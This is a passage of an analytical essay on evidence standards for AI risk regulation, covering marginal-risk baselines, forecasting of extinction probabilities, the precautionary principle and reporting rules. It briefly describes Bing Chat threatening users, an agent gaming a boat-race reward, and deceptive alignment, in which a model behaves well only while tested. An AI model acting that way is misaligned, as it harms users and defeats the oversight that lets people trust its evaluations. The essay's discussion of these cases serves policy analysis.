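*Beyond Automation* (2026), a controlled study of penetration testers, comes closer to a proper comparison. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Testers with access to language models performed better on average, but they also strayed much more often outside the systems they had permission to test. This is evidence of uplift, but the participants were not criminals, and the study did not measure harm.

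### The baseline problem

Every estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning the tools researchers compare the new model with. Bommasani, Kapoor and others suggested two baselines for open models, closed models and older technologies, in an early policy brief summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Estimates can differ greatly between the two, because an open model might add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with a chatbot released a month earlier.

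Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 1 percent a year with today's tools. A developer releases a model that raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 percent. A regulator compares the model with the tools already available, sees an increase of 0.1 percentage points and allows it. The next model raises the risk by another tenth, to 1.21 percent, and the regulator allows that too. After ten such models the risk is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 percent a year, although no single model added more than 0.25 percentage points. Over a decade, a yearly risk of 1 percent gives about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a yearly risk of 2.6 percent gives about 23 percent.

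The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that small marginal risks can accumulate until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. The problem is worse for open models because developers cannot recall them, so each release permanently raises the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to judge a new open release only against the previous one.

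The regulator could instead keep the baseline fixed by comparing every model with the tools that existed at the start, and set a limit of, say, 1.5 percent. The fourth model would pass at 1.46 percent and the fifth would fail at 1.61 percent.

The drawback is that the decision about the fifth model may no longer make much difference. If the first four are open, people can keep using them, and blocking the fifth reduces risk by only about 0.15 percentage points. Society loses the fifth model's benefits, and its developer can reasonably complain about being penalized for risks that others created.

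A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 participants still reported using AI occasionally. In a few years, an internet without AI may be so artificial that we learn little from it about how people work. Defenses change too, so a risk that was 1 percent at the start might be higher or lower now for reasons unrelated to AI.

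It seems best to use both baselines for different purposes. A comparison with current tools shows what blocking one model would achieve, while a fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become too high. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. But they also want developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, and to review periodically whether accumulated capability gains call for a different threshold. The weakness is that developers would do the reviewing, and Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the proposal, releases open models.

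### Casado's argument against new rules

Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Fortune (2024) described him as a particularly forceful voice among the investors who opposed SB 1047. Casado argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (December 2024) that governments should depart from their existing rules for computer systems only after they understand AI's marginal risks. He wrote that discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical, and appealed to "top AI academics" who had proposed the same approach.

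He had some good examples. Many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019. Far more powerful models had since been available for years, and he saw little effect from them on the threats people face. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 US presidential election. He concluded that AI appeared "tremendously safe" and that the best policy might be to invest in it aggressively.

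But Casado defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", while Kapoor and colleagues use the term for any increase in risk, including an increase in an old kind of harm. Fake sexual images are an old problem, so they might not count under Casado's definition, yet Kapoor and colleagues had found a considerable marginal risk from them ten months before he wrote. Casado also assumes part of what he needs to prove, because under his definition a risk is marginal only if it already justifies a large change in policy.

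Even with the original definition, Casado's conclusion does not follow. An unmeasured risk may be small or large. Arguing that we should not make new rules because we do not know the marginal risk assumes that those who want a rule must prove their case first. Kapoor and colleagues came fairly close to this premise. They advised policymakers to fund research and to consider further measures once the uncertainty had fallen and the risk had proved significant. They also wanted a good justification for any rule that would burden open developers. Casado therefore had some support for his position, but the premise is a policy judgment that no measurement of marginal risk can establish.

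a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* later took a more moderate position, accepting that new laws might be needed where existing ones fall short, provided that they are based on evidence and clearly define the marginal risks. But it still treats all new laws alike, including those that would make developers report the test results that outsiders may need to estimate the marginal risk.

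## What can count as evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened?

Medicine has the most formal rules for judging evidence. Gordon Guyatt, one of the physicians behind evidence-based medicine, later helped develop GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which health organizations use to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, have conflicting or imprecise results, or cover different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter, or if researchers have probably left unfavorable results unpublished. They can raise it if an effect is very large or grows with the dose, which is why the evidence that smoking is harmful is strong even though no long-term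 trial has randomly assigned people to smoke.

Most evidence about an AI catastrophe would get a "very low" rating under GRADE, because nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe and almost everything researchers can study involves weaker models or smaller harms than the ones people fear. That rating means that the true effect may be far from the estimate in either direction, not that the effect is small.

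Economic officials cannot be so strict. A central bank raises interest rates when its models predict inflation, because a rise takes a year or more to work. Bank regulators run stress tests, in which they calculate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. But inflation figures come out every month, so a central bank soon learns if its model is wrong, while someone who predicts an AI catastrophe may wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right.

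### Incidents, tests and experiments

The most convincing evidence that something can go wrong is that it already has. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. It could not hurt anyone, but the episode showed that a large company could release a product whose behavior it had not foreseen. The episode was much weaker evidence about how more capable systems would fail, partly because, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, Microsoft never published a report on the incident.

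Collections of incidents have a different weakness. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen academics, and Sayash Kapoor noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains what journalists found interesting. The number of entries might rise because of more harm, more use of AI or more reporters on the subject. Turning the count into a rate would also require knowing how often people used the same systems without trouble.

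Capability tests show what a model can do when testers ask it to. They are most useful as early warnings, since a model usually needs a dangerous skill before anyone can misuse it. But a high score alone does not show that a disaster is likely, because an attacker also needs motive, materials and a victim with poor defenses. A low score can also mislead if other users get more out of the model with better instructions or tools. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this was very weak evidence of whether it could practice law, because the exam mostly rewards legal knowledge. Safety tests have similar problems. Casper and colleagues cited a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mainly measured a model's general capability.

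Researchers also test models in invented situations. In one well-known case, an AI agent that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Such an experiment can prove that a type of failure is possible and help explain it, but it is poor evidence of how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situation to bring it out.

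Results on deception are the hardest to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that leading models had shown some deceptive behavior, but saw it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. If they are right, good behavior in a test proves little, since a dangerous model would pass too. But then no amount of good behavior could count against their view. To settle the matter, researchers would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of a model's goals from its internal workings.

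### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to check statements about what AI can do. Sanmi Koyejo, another of the seventeen academics, co-wrote it. The brief recommends that policymakers ask what exactly the claim is, what was tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65 percent. They found that a high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, and it largely fails to support some developers' claim that the model can reason like a graduate student in general.

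Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that their method also works for claims about risk, but they did not work through one. One such claim is that AI would enable a novice to make a biological weapon. Probably the best result in its favor is the finding by Zhang, Knight and colleagues that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The table applies the brief's five kinds of validity to this claim.

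| Kind of validity | What to ask | Answer for the weapon claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | No. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the weapon. |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an accepted standard? | Doubtful. No accepted standard exists, and the large randomized trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit. |
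| Construct | Does the test measure the ability in question? | Partly. It measures knowledge and analysis but not manual skill. |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Unknown. Volunteers in a study may differ from people who want to cause harm. |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on the result? | Officials might restrict useful research tools, or neglect controls on dangerous materials. |

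The claim therefore goes well beyond the test. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that AI helps novices considerably with the part of the work they can do at a computer. The evidence also does not show that AI cannot help a novice make a weapon, because the laboratory trial was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Salaudeen and colleagues warned that tests that do not measure what matters for safety may lead governments into either error, trusting unsafe systems or restricting safe ones.

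### What does a clean record show?

Casado and others have taken comfort from how little damage AI has done so far. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much reassurance such a record justifies.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

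(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

NASA's space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. For that record, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the risk per flight of 3/24, or 12.5 percent, and the exact formula gives 11.7 percent. The record alone therefore could not rule out a loss rate of about one flight in eight. Some NASA managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000, according to physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident. To confirm that figure from the record alone, NASA would have needed about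 300,000 flights in a row without a loss.

Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, the first 24 flights had a 70 percent chance of all succeeding, so the early record was likely even for a dangerous vehicle.

Casper and colleagues also used Challenger as a warning, but counted only that shuttle's nine earlier flights. With nine flights, the exact upper bound on the chance of failure is 28 percent. Counting the whole fleet's flights is more appropriate here, because the part that failed was a seal in a rocket booster, and all the shuttles used the same booster design. Even a simple count therefore depends on a judgment about which cases are alike.

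The record was also less clean than it looked. Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, and a count of lost shuttles leaves out these near misses. Conditions had changed too, since the morning of the accident was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any previous launch, and cold made the seals stiffer.

AI's record is much shorter if we count in years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there have been about four years of widespread use without a catastrophe. With so few years we need the exact formula, which puts the upper bound on the risk at 53 percent a year. If we count conversations instead, a billion safe ones would give an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion. That is a tiny risk for each conversation, but the next billion could still bring three catastrophes.

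Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence for people who already have some idea of the risk. If someone in 2022 thought annual risks of 1 percent and 20 percent were equally likely, four safe years should reduce their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 30 percent.

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, which is false for AI. Developers replace their models every few months, give them new tools and let them act with less supervision. Suppose that ten generations of a model each have one chance to cause a disaster, and that the risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each generation. There is a 57 percent chance that the first nine generations cause no disaster. If they cause none, the formula gives an upper bound of 28 percent on the risk per generation, but the tenth generation has a risk of 51 percent.

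Change can also make a technology safer, as it has in commercial aviation, and then the old record overstates the danger. We cannot use the formula to determine whether a technology is becoming safer or more dangerous. We need to know how the system works and what has changed. Human extinction is a special case, because anyone able to check the record will find that it has not happened.

### Theory and analogy

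If past experience is a poor guide, people have to reason about what could go wrong. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this with "survival stories", which are ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. The philosophers look for weaknesses in each story. For example, they doubt that alignment will save us, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours.

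A list like this helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't provide probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50 percent chance, assuming the others have failed, gets a 6 percent chance of destruction (0.5⁴), while someone who gives each 10 percent gets 66 percent (0.9⁴). The list may also be incomplete. We could add a fifth story in which something else saves us, but nobody knows how likely that is.

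A sharper criticism comes from *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay from the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. It argues that much of the case for AI risk consists of stories or ad hoc models built from guesses. The warning is fair for detailed scenarios, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to be true. But the essay reserves "evidence" for findings that have survived wide scrutiny and replication, and under that definition a theory would have no weight as evidence until someone had confirmed it.

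The history of the ozone layer suggests that this standard is too strict. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage it, but scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. Casper and colleagues quoted two historians of science, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that such predictions motivated people to look for damage. However, Molina and Rowland relied on chemical reactions that others could measure in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model comes to have one goal rather than another. Arguments about AI deserve more weight if they also lead to predictions that researchers can check soon.

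Analogies are easier to find than theories, but they are also easily misused. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factories had to change their whole layout. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster than they do, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with a comparison to COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The group acknowledged that it could be accused of choosing a case in which the worriers were right, and mentioned the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one in which they were wrong.

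The comparisons point to two possibilities for AI, slow adoption and sudden growth. Neither comparison is good evidence of which will happen, because the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. An analogy is more useful when it leads to a specific question, such as whether using AI requires the kind of slow reorganization that factories needed to use electricity.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of extinction?

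Many people try to summarize this evidence in a single number, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not rely on such numbers. They wrote that if two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence instead of simply accepting the number.

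In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways:

- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI there are no similar cases. People have tried the extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution, but neither tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **From a reliable model.** Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, which nobody can model in this way.
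- **From personal judgment.** A forecaster can ask others to trust a guess because earlier guesses were good. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that such guesses differ enormously and that nobody can check them.

Their example was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

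*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists an even wider range of estimates: 0 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades.

#### Could a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that nobody can measure skill at predicting very rare events. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. The other is more accurate, but each would have to make about a hundred million predictions before their scores differed detectably under a common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another. They concluded that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

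This claim is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which do not involve rare events. A tester looking for exaggerated probabilities would use only the questions about rare events. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. Testers could therefore detect a large exaggeration with a few hundred suitable questions. They still could not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

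The tournament's forecasters now have a partial track record. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Participants had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent.

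This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk over those of the AI experts. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on extinction. We therefore cannot yet tell from the track records whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, so the results support Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point.

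They were also unsure whether combining many forecasts would help, since most forecasters might share the same biases. In the tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual one, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends, which is impossible for an event with no trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, which people can check within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were close on most tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. One likely reason is that some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend.

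#### Who answers, and what do they mean?

Survey estimates of the risk depend on who is asked. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The researchers thought this was partly because people who were already worried chose to come.

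Expert opinion isn't necessarily reliable evidence either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Their low estimates of catastrophic risk might reflect good judgment about the technology, or they might not have thought much about the arguments.

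The other problem is that surveys define "catastrophe" differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported in 2026 that a panel of 272 experts had put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. In that survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI catastrophe, it meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. A policymaker who saw only the word "catastrophe" might think both surveys were about the same thing.

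#### The best replies

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that governments in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a guess about extinction is such a belief. They preferred policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They thought restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and wanted governments to reject them.

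A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also argued that a policy that works well if the risk is negligible should still be required to work reasonably well if the risk is high. This is the most damaging reply, because it accepts nearly everything they say about forecasts. Their argument against using high estimates to justify restrictions also rules out using low estimates as reassurance.

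They partly anticipated this. They discussed only why estimates might be too high, explaining that people who want restrictions have to justify them. Casado made the same assumption about the burden of proof, which does not follow from anything about forecasting.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between two kinds of risk. It calls a risk "speculative" if we are unsure whether it is really zero and could find out through research. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. The paper does not consider nuclear war speculative, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

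AI Futures Project rejected this distinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. A single unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change these figures greatly. AI Futures Project conceded that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but saw this as a difference of degree. It also complained more broadly that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain there was none.

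The asteroid is a slightly awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor because the risk was speculative in their sense, yet astronomers took it seriously enough to keep measuring until they had an answer. The two sides are close here, though, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

The published probabilities seem best treated as a record of what various people believe, not as measurements. So many informed people take extinction seriously that their arguments are worth investigating, but the difference between 3 and 5 percent carries almost no information.

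### Is the evidence skewed?

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons to think that researchers favor one answer when they collect evidence, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They argued that a government that looks only at existing evidence will therefore neglect some problems.

Developers disclose selectively, as Microsoft did after the Bing Chat episode. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For example, developers can fairly easily stop a model from openly insulting a group of people, but subtler prejudices survive in its associations. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they occur, which was the point of the Challenger example.

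They also criticized the research community, which is mostly white or Asian, English-speaking and male. Western researchers who study unfairness tend to concentrate on race and gender, and may miss divisions that matter more elsewhere, such as caste in India. One analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they were mostly about performance and rarely discussed ethics or users' rights. Much of the research also comes from companies that new laws would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, and a large majority of the computer science professors in one study had worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

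These problems are real, but not all of them hide catastrophic risk. Companies have reasons to conceal their failures, but also to exaggerate what their models can do. Salaudeen and colleagues described how developers turn narrow test results into sweeping claims. A company that overstates its model's knowledge of biology to impress customers also makes the model look more dangerous.

Dramatic risks may get more attention because they are easier to measure. Researchers can test whether a model finds software flaws or answers questions about viruses, but they can hardly test whether it slowly weakens trust in institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that safety researchers concentrate on harmful capabilities and know remarkably little about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

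The makeup of the profession is a good reason to expect researchers to overlook harm to people unlike themselves, but a much weaker reason to expect them to overlook extinction, which would kill them too. Their beliefs could also lead them to overestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that people often go into AI because they think it will change the world, and that in the AI safety community a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment. Forecasters may have a similar bias, because many come from circles that already worry about extinction.

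Anyone who relies on the historical record can miss the risk of a catastrophe that has no precedent. But a false prediction of such a catastrophe is also hard to disprove if it gives no date, because any number of safe years is consistent with it.

Selective disclosure remains the strongest part of the case. A company sees its own failed tests and accidents first, and it loses customers and invites regulation if it publishes them. Outsiders can often test a company's boasts by trying the model, but they cannot investigate accidents they have never heard of. The public evidence therefore probably understates failures inside companies, though nobody outside can say by how much.

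The remedy Casper and colleagues proposed applies whichever way the evidence is skewed. If developers had to document their tests and let outsiders examine them, a reviewer could catch an exaggerated danger as well as a hidden one.

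## When is it reasonable to regulate before strong evidence exists?

Governments often have to decide what to do about a risk before researchers have finished studying it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work or that cause harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

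People with different views of the 2024 statement worked on this report. Bommasani and Casper were in the writing group, and Narayanan, Nelson and Varoquaux were senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so they did not have to agree on how to resolve the dilemma.

The dilemma is worse for AI because the evidence goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve from month to month. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial with novices, for instance, developers had already released better models. A government that waits will learn more about old models, but may not learn any more about the ones it has to regulate.

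### The precautionary principle

Environmental officials have faced the same problem for about fifty years. In the mid-1970s Germany began to base its environmental policy on *Vorsorge*, or precaution, and the idea later spread into international agreements. The best-known version, in the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further by calling for the people who propose a risky activity to bear the burden of proof.

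The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made the main objection to strong versions like this one. He argued that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. In the case of AI, a new model might help a terrorist make a weapon, but a ban on the model might delay a vaccine. Nobody can rule out either harm, so a strict reading forbids both the model and the ban. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they feel losses more than missed gains, and because they concentrate on vivid dangers, however unlikely. He accepted, however, that even a low risk may justify regulation, much as people buy insurance against unlikely accidents.

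His objection is a problem for *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on AI and human extinction. It argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate this risk even though its probability is unclear, and that the benefits of AI do not justify delay. But patients whom AI might help cure also have a right to life. Extinction would be far worse than a delayed cure, but using that to justify regulation means comparing the size and likelihood of two harms, and the principle alone does not settle that comparison.

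In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the precautionary principle. They say that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that the strong version contradicts itself. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid the dilemma by limiting the principle to cases where we know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it has only minor drawbacks, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Hardly any AI proposal would meet these conditions, because nobody knows of a rule that is sure to work and has only minor drawbacks.

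Steel argues that a precaution should be in proportion to how plausible and how severe the threat is. He adds that the version of the precautionary principle used to support a precaution must not also count against it, and that governments should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that meet this condition. "Ban anything that might cause irreversible harm" cannot justify a ban on AI, because the ban might cause irreversible harm too. A duty to report test results to a regulator meets the condition much more easily, since it is hard to think of a plausible way for it to cause a disaster.

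Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, notes that scholars agree at least that precaution is justified only when the threat is a realistic possibility. That does not help much with AI, because Li and Bengio disagree about whether the worst scenarios are realistic.

The Rio wording is also compatible with the academics' statement, because a high evidentiary standard requires less than full certainty. A government could accept both and still not know how much evidence it needs.

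### How likely does the danger have to be?

A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p over some period and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is pL. A rule that removes a fraction e of the risk reduces the expected loss by epL. If the rule costs C over the same period, it is worth having when epL > C, which means

p > C/(eL)

The table applies this to two rules, with invented figures and a loss of $1 trillion.

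| | Strict rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Fraction of the risk removed (e) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Benefit if the catastrophe were certain (eL) | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Lowest probability that justifies the rule | 2% | 0.2% |

The reporting rule does a tenth as much good as the strict rule at a hundredth of the cost, so a danger one-tenth as likely is enough to justify it. If the government can adopt only one, the strict rule becomes the better choice when the probability of the danger exceeds about 2.2 percent.

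This supports part of the statement. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", and more expensive rules do generally require the danger to be more likely. But on these figures, a government should spend $10 billion on a danger that has a 2 percent chance of happening, and most people would not call that a high standard of evidence.

The probability of a danger is also different from the strength of the evidence for it. Someone might estimate a 5 percent risk from years of careful measurement or from a guess. If the government must decide today and cannot learn more, both estimates have the same effect on the calculation. The difference matters when the government can still learn more, because new evidence is much more likely to change a guess.

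#### What is the information worth?

Reporting can be valuable even if it prevents no harm directly. Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 5 percent. Their average estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%. That is below 2 percent, so they should not adopt the strict rule yet.

Now suppose they could learn from developers' reports which figure is right before any disaster. If the risk is 5 percent, they adopt the strict rule, which has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $25 billion, and costs $10 billion, for a net gain of $15 billion. There is a 20 percent chance that the risk is 5 percent, so the information is worth 0.2 × $15 billion, or $3 billion, which is thirty times the cost of the reporting rule. Even if the reports had only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question in time, they would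 be worth $300 million.

Information can also prevent a government from regulating too much. If officials thought the two figures equally likely, their average estimate would be 2.55 percent, and they would adopt the strict rule immediately for an expected net gain of $2.75 billion. If they could learn the true figure first, they would pay for the rule only if they needed it, and their expected gain would rise to $7.5 billion. So people who expect the risk to be small also have a reason to want reporting.

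These calculations assume that the reports are honest and that officials act on them, because a reporting rule is worth nothing if nobody reads the reports.

#### Where does the calculation fail?

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows p. The published estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to put into the formula, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave. The formula can still help if every plausible estimate is above a rule's threshold, because people can then support the rule without agreeing on a number. The reporting rule probably meets this condition more easily than the strict one because its threshold is lower.

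The fraction e is uncertain too, but people debate it much less. The statement's condition for strong laws also omits it, requiring evidence of the danger but not evidence that the law would reduce it. If a strict rule only drove developers to countries with weaker rules, e might be zero or negative, and then no probability of harm, however high, would justify the rule.

Rules also have side effects that their official cost omits. Suppose the strict rule delays medical advances worth $40 billion. Its full cost is then $50 billion, and the threshold rises from 2 to 10 percent. Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle applies equally to this calculation, because the result depends on whether the analyst counts the delayed medical advances.

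If we treat a permanent loss such as human extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold for regulating falls to zero and almost any rule is justified, including rules that contradict each other. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar issue about climate change when he argued that a small chance of catastrophe might outweigh all the more likely outcomes. William Nordhaus replied that such a catastrophe would require several improbable things at once, including governments staying complacent as the warning signs grew. The same reply can be made about some AI risks, but not about those that give little warning.

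The calculation also assumes that a government decides only once, although it can usually regulate later. That often favors waiting, which might produce better evidence. But if developers publish the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, a later rule will do less good. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability needed to justify the strict rule would rise from 2 percent to 10 percent.

### Process and substantive regulation

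Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation.

The academics accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that the less we know, the more we need process regulation, meaning rules that make developers test, document and report. They list 15 such rules, none of which depends on which risk turns out to be serious. These include registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

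Casper and colleagues' best argument is that companies may avoid recording dangers when no rule requires them to. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues cite guidance that warns about an engineer emailing his supervisor about a design flaw. A company that follows such advice will produce less evidence of danger whether or not its products are safe. Waiting does not solve this problem, but a legal duty to keep records might. They also suggest that courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so that careless companies stand out.

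Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would be too burdensome. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that reporting would lead to heavier regulation later. They concede that it might, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer about legislatures but a weaker one about lawsuits, where honest records may hurt a company even if its competitors are no safer.

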